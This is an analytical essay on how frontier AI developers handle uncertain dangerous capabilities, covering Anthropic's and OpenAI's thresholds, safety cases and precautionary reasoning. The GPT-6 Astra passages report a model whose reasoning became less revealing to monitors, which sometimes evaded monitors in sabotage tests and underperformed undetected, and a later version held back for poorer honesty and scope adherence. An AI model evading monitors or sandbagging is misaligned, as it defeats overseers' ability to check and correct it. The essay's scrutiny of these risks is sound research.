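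The same announcement is less clear about whether the policy required Anthropic to apply the stronger standard. Anthropic says the standard is required when it hasn't established that a model is far enough below the threshold, but also presents its decision as a cautious one that the policy "allows". The outcome for Opus 4 was the same either way, but if the precaution is optional, a company under commercial pressure can skip it without breaking its own rules.

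Anthropic also decided how demanding the precaution would be. Eight days before the release, it revised the policy so that ASL-3 security did not have to withstand attacks by any sophisticated insiders. Previously, the policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. There may have been good reasons for the change, but it shows that a developer can accept the burden of proof and still weaken the precautions required when it fails to meet that burden.

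No one outside the company decided whether it had met the burden, either. In an online discussion of the policy's 2024 revision, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one commenter responded to a complaint that chief executives have a strong incentive to release models. The commenter thought the role of the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy was to approve or reject an "affirmative case" that a model was below the threshold. Both points can be true, but an affirmative case provides less assurance when the person judging it wants to release the model. Newman and colleagues conclude more broadly that government, academics and civil society should help set and oversee the thresholds.

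### OpenAI's precautionary "High" ratings

OpenAI reached a similar position in June 2025, when it announced that its models were approaching the High threshold in biology and began to strengthen safeguards and bring in outside experts. In July it launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the system as High in biology and chemistry and turned on the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

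OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, was the first it treated as High in that area, as a precaution and without definitive evidence. OpenAI has since described three layers of cyber safeguards: training the model to refuse, classifiers that monitor the whole system, and later detection and disruption of abusers. It says it has strengthened them with each launch.

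Whether a model has a dangerous capability is harder to establish in biology than in cybersecurity. No responsible tester would run the decisive experiment for a biological threshold, which would be to let novices try to make a weapon, so assessors use substitutes such as knowledge tests and harmless laboratory tasks. In cybersecurity, testers can let a model attack real software on isolated machines and see whether it gets in. A precautionary rating may therefore last indefinitely in biology, but in cybersecurity it can be temporary, until testers have better results.

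One drawback of these ratings is that they are ambiguous. "High" can mean either that OpenAI found the capability or that it could not rule it out. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but a legislator or bank that wants to know what current models can do needs to know which meaning applies.

### GPT-6 Astra

The most detailed public example concerns a higher threshold, the Critical level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws of every severity, and build working attacks on them, in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. It also reaches this level if it can devise and carry out new strategies for attacking well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI had placed its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High or below.

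On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of internal test results and expert judgement, and testing was still under way.

OpenAI did not wait for it to finish. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection of the weights. It extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent (a system that takes actions by itself), including in training and testing. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this could be the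 first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber concerns.

Work on Astra did not stop altogether, and not every pause that summer resulted from the rule-out standard. OpenAI also paused some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks in response to its agents' attack on Hugging Face, in which Astra had no part. It held back certain larger training runs for future versions of Astra for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August. Those decisions concerned the security of the training environment, unlike the 7 August decision, which concerned what the model might be able to do.

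The further evaluations combined automated tests with assessments by experts. Astra got a perfect score on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have been in the model's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, with less computation, and found two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, it found unknown weaknesses in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system and combined them into working attacks.

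On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. It did not specify which of the two conditions the model met, but its plain-language summary resembles the first. OpenAI wrote that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The summary omits the word "critical" from the condition, and the published examples are a browser and an operating system, not a power grid or a payment network. OpenAI may have had more evidence than it described, and much of the world's critical infrastructure runs on ordinary operating systems. Still, if the rule had required proof before OpenAI tightened its controls, people could have argued for weeks about whether two kinds of software count as "many" critical systems. Because the rule OpenAI followed did not require proof, the company had already tightened its controls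 25 days earlier, and the argument affected only the label.

The designation did not prevent a release either. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September after deciding that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It initially limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusal is only one of several safeguards, so the remaining 8.5% does not measure how often an attacker would succeed.

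Once OpenAI had accepted that the capability might be present, the case for release depended on the safeguards, and the evidence for those was mixed. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope, but that its written reasoning, which OpenAI's monitors check for signs of misconduct, had become less revealing. When testers instructed the model to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded in sabotage tasks, and it could deliberately underperform in tests without detection. OpenAI stresses that these results come mainly from tests in which people told the model to evade oversight. Even so, the company held the safeguards to a less strict standard than the capability. Applying the same standard to both would require it to rule out serious evasion as well.

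### How much depends on the word "novel"

Anthropic reached a different kind of conclusion about biological and chemical weapons in its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company now uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known types of weapon and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It acknowledged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed CB-2.

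These statements are consistent. An expert team might use a model to produce a known agent faster and with fewer failures, which could be serious help even though the weapon isn't new. But the classification then depends heavily on the word "novel". If Anthropic had defined the upper threshold as significant help to well-resourced attackers, Mythos 5 would have crossed it, according to Anthropic's own finding.

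The distinction is defensible if a novel weapon would be much harder to contain than a known one, and if the CB-1 safeguards are good enough against expert attackers. The second condition deserves more scrutiny, because Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 protections when the main worry was a novice following the model's instructions. A team of specialists could ask for isolated pieces of advice that look like normal research, and the ASL-3 classifiers were not designed to block such requests.

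A judgment that a model has not crossed a threshold can be a best estimate, but ruling out that it has requires more confidence. That confidence is particularly hard to reach for novel weapons, because testers have no agreed set of examples to test against. With Astra, OpenAI treated strong results near the threshold as a reason to act before it had a best estimate. An assessor applying the same standard to Mythos 5 would want to know how sure Anthropic was that the capability was absent.

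### What version 3 of Anthropic's policy changed

The CB thresholds belong to version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and works differently from the version that covered Opus 4. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.0 as an attempt to keep what had worked, fix what had not, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

Under the old policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a threshold, it had to apply a fixed package of safeguards. Version 3 largely replaces these packages with a general requirement to make a strong argument that the risk is under control. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that for known biological and chemical weapons, the aim is a strong argument that small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic sets out its evidence, threat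 models and safeguards in Risk Reports every three to six months, and if it releases a new model between reports, it must explain what has changed.

The developer still formally bears the burden of proof, and in one respect that burden has grown, because a strong argument has to cover the safeguards as well as the test scores. But failing to meet it now has weaker consequences for the developer. Mowshowitz points out that the new policy does not block a release while the argument is incomplete. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier commitment to hold back potentially unsafe models regardless of what others do, reasoning that if one developer paused while less careful competitors continued, the world could end up less safe. As Mowshowitz reads the policy, the firm commitment to hold back now applies only while Anthropic is ahead.

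His main complaint is that a company can always convince itself. "They promise make a good argument. They decide what is a good argument," he writes. He also notes that Anthropic dropped radiological weapons, nuclear weapons and cyber operations from the areas the policy covers. A developer doesn't have to rule out a capability for which it has no threshold, so dropping an area removes that requirement. Dropping cyber operations is especially odd because OpenAI's most consequential rule-out decision six months later was about cybersecurity.

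*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, is more sympathetic. It argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company wouldn't follow. It also supports the new reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose. However, it raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

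GovAI is probably right that a promise nobody expects a company to keep gives little protection. But the old promise also let outsiders check whether Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to a model it hadn't cleared, whereas they can hardly check whether an argument is "strong". External review, which the policy provides for in certain circumstances, could restore some of that outside scrutiny. Later revisions appear to have kept this approach. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of 8 July, has the same main chapters as version 3.0 and still includes an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

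### From capability tests to safety cases

OpenAI has also moved towards arguments about overall safety, but it wants them earlier. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers in other safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and conceded that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

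Under several of the guidelines, doubt about safety is a reason to stop a training run. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, with any unconvinced reviewer able to veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time, the affected run should pause automatically. Responsibility for the safety case should also count in the performance reviews of the managers who run the training.

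The technical guidelines cover the model's behaviour, containment and monitoring, but not internal or external deployment. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they include tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with levels at which training must stop, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thought that following all of them would be far better than existing practice. But he doubted that they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they work through a list of hazards. He would also give the board and technical staff the power to veto a run, so that it isn't limited to one level of management.

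Seven weeks later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. It cited the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of the company's caution. But OpenAI's head of safety systems explained that the model had done worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and of staying within its authorised scope, so the decision rested on evidence of a problem rather than a failure to rule one out.

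OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, presents the broadest version of the idea. In it, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose shared standards that would require companies to show they have adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. For the first such level, they would focus on whether people can still monitor how the models work, because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as capability grows, as with Astra's less revealing reasoning.

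OpenAI prefers to decide when a model reaches a level by combining other evaluations with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. This would avoid much of the difficulty with Opus 4 and Astra, because a developer can measure perplexity directly and needn't establish whether a novice could make a weapon. General capability would trigger the review, and the dispute would then be about the safeguards.

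But perplexity is a crude trigger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that laboratories can't easily compare their figures and that the measure misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI calculated its published figures with its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. The proposal puts the burden of proof on developers but doesn't specify who would judge their evidence, who would enforce the limits, or what role governments would have.

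### The cost of acting on doubt

The most immediate objection to this view is that it leads to false alarms. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run. It warned that they might interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic admitted that its ASL-3 classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions.

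How much this matters depends on the field. Few people have a legitimate need for detailed help with every stage of making a weapon, so a narrow filter blocks little legitimate work. But security engineers do many of the same things as attackers, and when a safeguard stops them, a flaw may go unfixed for longer. OpenAI has responded by giving vetted defenders wider access through its Daybreak programme. That should reduce these delays, but small firms and volunteers who maintain widely used software may find it hard to get vetted.

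A second worry is that no strong model could ever meet the standard. *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay by a former White House staff member, describes what happened in 2026 after the US government began to decide which frontier models the public could use. It argues that nobody knew what a company had to show, so the government would refuse every request until someone wrote a standard.

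The objection is a good one against an open-ended demand to prove safety, but it applies less to the company policies. Anthropic could release Opus 4 and OpenAI could release ChatGPT agent once they had applied known safeguards, without having to prove that either was harmless. Even at the Critical level, OpenAI went from doubt to release in less than four weeks. The standard prohibits release only when no adequate safeguard exists. Developers that publish their models' weights may already be in that position, because they can't monitor or block what people do with a copy. Mowshowitz thinks that open-weight models presumably cannot meet Anthropic's standard for known biological and chemical weapons.

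The remaining objection is that safeguards lose their meaning if they are always on. Anthropic reserved the right to remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold, but by the time of version 3, Mowshowitz expected essentially all of Anthropic's new models to need them. Although permanent safeguards can still work well, the threshold no longer distinguishes one new model from another, and staff have less reason to keep testing for a capability when the result will change nothing.

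Developers can respond by setting a higher threshold and asking whether the capability it describes can be ruled out, as Anthropic does with CB-2. This is harder for OpenAI in cybersecurity, because Critical is the top level of its framework. A model much more capable than Astra would get the same rating, so only the safety case could show whether safeguards built for Astra were still enough.

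## The view that unlisted or merely possible routes count

A developer can rule out every capability on its list and still miss a danger, because the list contains only capabilities that someone has thought of. Two claims start from this fact. The moderate claim is that a risk assessment must allow for pathways nobody has described. The strong claim is that any possibility of catastrophe, however slight, is reason enough to act. The two are easy to confuse, but most arguments against the strong claim do not refute the moderate one.

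### Listed risks and total risk

Collman, Rogero and Brewer make the fullest case for the moderate claim about AI in their April 2025 essay, *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*. The three belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) but write in their own names. They compare AI development to walking into a minefield. A careful person avoids the mines she can detect, gets better at detecting them, and allows for the ones she can't yet detect. In their view, the developers' safety policies do best at the first task and almost entirely neglect the third.

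Collman and colleagues mainly object that developers identify individual risks instead of estimating the total. Anthropic, for example, promised a compelling case that it had not left out any threat model with substantial risk. They point out that this is weaker than showing that all the omitted threat models together carry little risk. If a developer leaves out 200 independent pathways, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in catastrophe, no single pathway looks substantial, but the chance that at least one ends in catastrophe is about 2%.

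They also argue that capabilities tend to rise together, so a model that crosses a listed threshold has plausibly crossed other dangerous ones that nobody listed. Safeguards for the listed capability may not address the others. A single harm can also have several sufficient causes. They suggest that any one of three abilities might be enough to create an engineered pathogen, namely deep practical knowledge of biology, a strong general ability to learn skills, or a talent for long-term planning and delegation. They assert this without testing it, but if they are right, a developer that tests only biological knowledge would miss the other two routes.

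Their second complaint is that several policies treated a model's test score as an upper bound on its ability. A score is a lower bound, because it shows only what testers managed to get out of the model. As part of their evidence, they reprint sentences from the policies with the missing qualifiers added, changing models that "pose risks" to models that the company assesses to pose risks. This is better evidence of loose wording than of loose testing. But they also find a more serious gap, which is that none of the policies adequately allowed for false negatives, where a test misses a capability the model has.

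The third complaint is that developers leave out what they don't understand. In its March 2025 policy, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood". Collman and colleagues reply that a developer could justify leaving out a risk with a well-supported claim that it is below some stated percentage, but not by saying that it is poorly understood. They see persuasion as an obvious counterexample to Anthropic's assurance that it had omitted nothing substantial.

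As a remedy, they propose that each developer publish figures for its estimated total risk, the reliability of its safeguards, the error rates of its tests, and the remaining risk it would accept, and explain how it arrived at each. The total would include unknown pathways, for which a crude guess would be acceptable, such as a 5% chance of catastrophe by some route nobody anticipated. They argue that even an order-of-magnitude estimate is useful, since a 20% chance of disaster and a 0.2% chance have very different practical implications. A developer whose estimated risk exceeded the expected benefits would have to stop.

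The essay covers OpenAI's framework of December 2023, Anthropic's of March 2025, and documents that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI issued in February 2025. Several have since changed, some towards the essay's position and some away from it. Anthropic's version 3 calls for a strong argument that risk is under control, which is closer to what the essay argued for, but it still doesn't require a number. The essay criticised Meta for considering only catastrophes to which it could trace a causal pathway, and OpenAI has since adopted the same condition in version 2 of its framework.

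The Frontier Model Forum reported in June 2025 that some developers research unknown or emerging risks, but researching such risks does not add them to an estimate of total risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), which compares the frameworks with international risk management standards, still lists "predefined frontier risks" among the frameworks' main mechanisms. The broader complaint now has support outside MIRI. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that emerging safety practices often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

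### Who holds the strong claim

Collman and colleagues think that frontier research is very likely to end in a disaster on the scale of human extinction, so they aren't asking anyone to act on a tiny probability and don't need the strong claim. That claim comes instead from environmental policy and decision theory.

The precautionary principle is roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* contrasts two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further and calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm", even if nobody has fully established the causes and effects.

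Neither version specifies how plausible a threat must be. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, observe that on the weakest reading of Wingspread, the slightest indication of harm would call for precaution, and every risky activity would qualify. They also describe an even more extreme version, the "catastrophe principle", which calls for precaution whenever a catastrophe is possible for all anyone knows. The philosopher Neil Manson, who named this principle, formulated it to criticise it.

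Defenders of the strong claim are hard to find. The philosopher Hans Jonas came fairly close in 1984, when he wrote that people should give more weight to prophecies of doom than to prophecies of bliss, but as Turner and Hartzell complain, he never explained how much more. *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty, systemic risk* reserves the precautionary principle for irreversible ruin, such as extinction, and leaves local risks to ordinary risk management. Limiting the principle to such harms doesn't commit anyone to acting on every imaginable route to them.

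The other source is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose extinction would prevent a trillion trillion future lives. Then an action that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a quadrillion would be worth a billion lives in expectation, more than almost any other action. Philosophers often discuss such cases as a problem for expected value theory rather than as advice.

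### Possibilities on both sides

Almost nothing has a probability of zero. Even a proof that some disaster is impossible leaves a small chance of it, because the proof may contain a mistake. A rule to act on any nonzero possibility therefore applies to every action, including the precaution itself. Manson objects to the catastrophe principle on these grounds and compares it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal suffering. Critics of the wager reply that God might punish people who believe for that reason. Similarly, halting AI development might prevent a catastrophe, or it might deprive people of the tool that would have stopped a pandemic, so the rule supports halting and continuing equally.

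Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, turned this objection into a method for the debate about nanotechnology. Critics feared that the technology would lead to mind control and self-replicating machines, while enthusiasts hoped it would end disease. Hansson uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an inference from "this can happen" to "we should prevent it" or "we should bring it about". People can invent an unlimited number of these arguments, because almost any action can set off a chain of events that ends in war or in something wonderful.

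Hansson accepts some arguments from mere possibility. In one example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. A bystander warns him that it might be loaded. There is no reason at all to think it is, but the visitor should heed the warning because he would only be giving up a joke. The same form of argument is much weaker against research on tiny devices that deliver drugs to an organ. The devices might turn out to be toxic after many years of use, but they might also cure diseases better than current treatments.

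He proposes two tests. In the first, the test of alternative effects, someone looks for an opposite outcome that is at least as plausible and important. Brain implants might let a government control people, but they might also let disabled people control their own limbs. In the second, the test of alternative causes, someone checks whether the same outcome is just as plausible without the technology. Critics warned that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor, but almost any useful invention might do the same, so the warning is a poor argument against nanotechnology in particular. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* similarly argues that such arguments look hard to refute but can be overcome by combining science with careful analysis, and that speculative scenarios can distract from more urgent problems.

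The claim that an advanced AI system might destroy humanity by a route nobody has described fails both tests if it is only a bare possibility. AI might also save humanity by such a route, and humanity might perish by one without AI. To pass, the claim needs a reason to think AI is special. Collman and colleagues argue that most human projects have outcomes within known bounds (a badly built bridge will not kill a billion people), whereas nobody knows the bounds for a system that may surpass people in unprecedented ways. Hansson's criteria for identifying the more serious uncertainties are similar, and include novelty and a lack of limits in space and time. The argument is a reason to take the claim seriously, but it doesn't show how probable the claim is.

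Hansson's work also gives some support to the moderate claim. One of the two fallacies he warns against is reasoning only from possibilities that someone has already raised. A developer commits this fallacy if it assesses only the routes on its own list, as does a campaigner who considers only one favoured disaster scenario.

### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue, is the best-known argument against multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky had named the problem two years earlier. In the dialogue, a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet anyway and claims to have magical powers. Pascal maximises expected utility and places no upper limit on how much he values additional days of happy life. He puts the chance that the mugger has such powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion.

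The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will deliver at one in 10 quadrillion. Multiplying the two gives 100 days, so Pascal expects to gain 99 and hands over the wallet. The mugger provided no serious evidence and only had to ask how strongly Pascal doubted him, then name a reward large enough to outweigh the doubt.

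Pascal could escape the mugging by doubting bigger promises more. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, points out that Bostrom's Pascal does this early in the dialogue, when he gives the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of returning ten times the money but a much lower chance of returning 2,000 times as much. If his confidence always falls at least as fast as the promised reward grows, a bigger promise never improves the offer. But he would need a reason for his confidence to fall that fast at every scale. Russell (2022), in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, continues the story with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities, and explores how far that would protect him from future muggers. Pascal could also accept a limit on how good an outcome can be. That would stop the mugger, but it might make Pascal indifferent between some very large disasters.

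People often compare arguments about AI catastrophe to the mugger's argument in *Pascal's mugging*. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues for a low threshold for action when the possible disaster is very large, replies that the comparison is irrelevant because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". This answer is good only for readers who accept those probabilities. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging compares work on such causes to voting, where one person is very unlikely to change the result but nobody feels swindled.

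The voting comparison shows why the basis for a small probability matters. A voter knows how ballots decide elections and can estimate the chance of a tie, but Pascal has no such basis for his one in 10 quadrillion. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* complicates this contrast with a mugger who wants a free pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future and a realistic, though infinitesimal, chance that an everyday action will affect it. Plausible stakes are therefore not enough to distinguish an AI risk argument from Pascal's mugging. The argument differs to the extent that it has evidence for its probability and doesn't rely only on the size of the stakes.

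### Limiting precaution to realistic outcomes

Most philosophers who defend precaution add a condition to exclude fantasies. The Internet Encyclopedia describes the best-known attempt, by Stephen Gardiner. He starts from maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is much too cautious as a general rule. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner would therefore apply it only under four conditions:

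- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

The last condition rules out the mugger's threat and most invented disasters. For AI, the second condition is at least as restrictive. Many people care a great deal about what AI could add to medicine or incomes, so for them Gardiner's rule would not justify a halt even if the danger were realistic. Someone who thinks no such gain could compensate for extinction would disagree, even if they accepted all the same facts about AI.

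*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's version matches people's intuitions about the central cases. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, discusses a mathematical argument by Martin Peterson against using a precise precautionary principle as a decision rule. A less rigid approach is to give the worst cases extra weight without letting them decide everything. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) defends a version of this, arguing that people may reasonably pay more attention to bad outcomes even when they know the probabilities.

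"Realistic" also needs a standard. Turner and Hartzell argue that if the standard is too low, everything counts as a threat, but if it is too high, the precautionary principle no longer applies where science is uncertain, which is where people wanted to use it. Unlisted pathways make this dilemma worse because Shue's test, for example, requires a well-understood mechanism, and a pathway nobody has described can't have one.

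Assessors can avoid this problem by judging unlisted routes as a class. They can't tell whether a particular unknown route is realistic, but they can ask how often developers of comparable technologies have missed something important, and how well the current technology is understood. David Resnik, another defender of precaution, accepts analogy and precedent as grounds for calling a threat plausible, and an assessor could have both for the class as a whole. This supports the moderate claim without requiring assessors to take Pascal's mugger seriously, because there is no comparable record of strangers with magical powers.

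### When the safety argument may be wrong

Franklin, in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, remarks that philosophers can amuse themselves with strange gods and arbitrary payoffs, but safety engineers at nuclear power plants cannot. Yet practical assessors face a related problem whenever their own calculations produce a very small number. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) studies this problem in the case of particle colliders, which some people feared could destroy the Earth.

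Imagine a safety report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is correct only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

The first term is the risk if the argument is sound, and the second is the risk if it has a flaw. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance of a flaw, and a one in ten thousand chance of catastrophe if there is one. The first term is then almost exactly one in a billion, and the second is one in ten million. Their sum is about a hundred times the report's figure, and 99% of it comes from the possible flaw.

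| Change to the example | Total chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No change | About 1 in 10 million |
| The report's own figure falls to 1 in a trillion | Still about 1 in 10 million |
| The chance of catastrophe, given a flaw, rises to 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 1 million |
| A second, independent argument supports the same figure | About 1 in 900 million |

The third row uses the values from Ord and colleagues' example. The last row assumes that the second argument is as reliable as the first, that either one is enough to keep the risk at one in a billion, and that the risk is still one in ten thousand if both fail. Calculating more precisely within one argument barely lowers the risk estimate here, while adding a separate argument lowers it about ninetyfold.

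A one in a thousand chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that leading journals get. Expert physicists also make serious mistakes. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored a reaction involving one form of lithium.

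Some physicists suggested that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States might create "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter too. Dar, De Rujula and colleagues replied in 1999 that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars, and calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so even an error rate of one in ten thousand per step would give a 0.3% chance of a mistake somewhere.

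In 2005, after the machine had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in the original safety argument. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because even if planets were often destroyed, anyone considering the question would be on one that had survived. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The original argument was flawed, but its conclusion that the risk was low still held, so the chance of catastrophe when a safety argument is flawed can be far below one.

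The main fear about the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was that it would create a black hole. Giddings and Mangano replied in 2008 with three arguments. Black holes of that size should evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have stopped inside the Earth and other bodies without harm. If both arguments failed, the long lives of certain dense stars would still show that no black hole able to consume the Earth quickly exists. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers part of the risk left by the previous one.

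The physicists published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure of less than 1 in 10^40 at a conference. By the formula, almost all the remaining risk would come from the chance that the reasoning behind such a figure was wrong.

The hardest numbers in the formula are matters of judgement. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give P(X|not A), and that guess can reverse a decision. With 6.5 billion people on Earth, their figure for the world population, a one in ten million chance of the planet's destruction amounts to about 650 expected deaths, and a one in a million chance to about 6,500. If society would accept at most 1,000, their purely illustrative limit, the collider would be acceptable only on the first estimate. The limit itself, and how to count future generations,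 must also be decided outside the formula. Ord and colleagues concluded that the existing report should not be the final word on safety, and asked for more analysis by a group with expertise beyond physics.

Some readers worried that the same reasoning would prohibit dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that it won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. This answer is close to Hansson's test of alternative causes. The collider was different because physicists had proposed mechanisms, though very doubtful ones.

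### The same calculation for AI

Collman and colleagues' 5% for unanticipated pathways is roughly the second term of this formula, with the developer's list and tests in place of the physicists' argument. A small chance of error matters less for AI than for physics, because nobody has an argument that puts the risk of an advanced model at one in a billion, and a small chance of error adds little to an estimate that is already high. But the chance of error is probably much larger for AI, because a safety argument depends on the list of threats, the tests and how well testers drew out the model's abilities, and a capable model might deliberately underperform.

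Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer estimates the risk from its listed pathways at 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 5 chance that the list or the tests missed something important, and a 1 in 50 chance of catastrophe if they did. The total risk is then about 1 in 200, nearly five times the developer's estimate. A second safety argument would help only if it were independent of the first, because two arguments that rely on the same list or tests can fail for the same reason.

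Sceptics can fairly ask where such numbers come from. A developer could write 0.1% for unknown pathways as easily as 5%, and no experiment would show which was right. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares the problem with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had warned of disaster without large statistical trials. When doing nothing is one of the choices, people have to use rough probabilities drawn from expert opinion. Collman and colleagues add that the numbers are partly meant to provoke argument about them. Publishing a figure would at least expose a developer's optimism to criticism, but the figure would still be weak evidence for a decision as serious as halting. More elaborate risk models would contain the same guess.

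Without a pathway, a developer also can't choose a specific safeguard. It can still adopt protections that don't depend on knowing the route, such as releasing a model in stages, watching for unexpected behaviour and keeping the ability to shut it down. Engineers took a similar approach before they had advanced methods for calculating loads, giving pressure vessels thicker walls than later designs needed. Collman and colleagues mention this practice but note that some of those vessels still failed through brittle fracture despite the extra thickness.

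## The view that probabilities should replace the credible-or-not decision

Collman and colleagues ask developers to give a numerical estimate of the risk from routes nobody has listed. Some risk analysts want numerical estimates for the listed routes too, instead of sorting them into credible and not credible. They would build a risk model for each route and compare the estimated likelihood and harm with a preset risk threshold.

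Proponents of this view object that an assessor who calls a route "credible" has drawn a line without saying where. One expert may dismiss a route because she puts its chance at one in 1,000, while another keeps it on the list at one in 10,000 because the harm would be enormous. They disagree about where to draw the line, even though they seem to disagree about the route. The label also gives no sense of scale, since routes with a 2% chance and a 40% chance can both be "credible".

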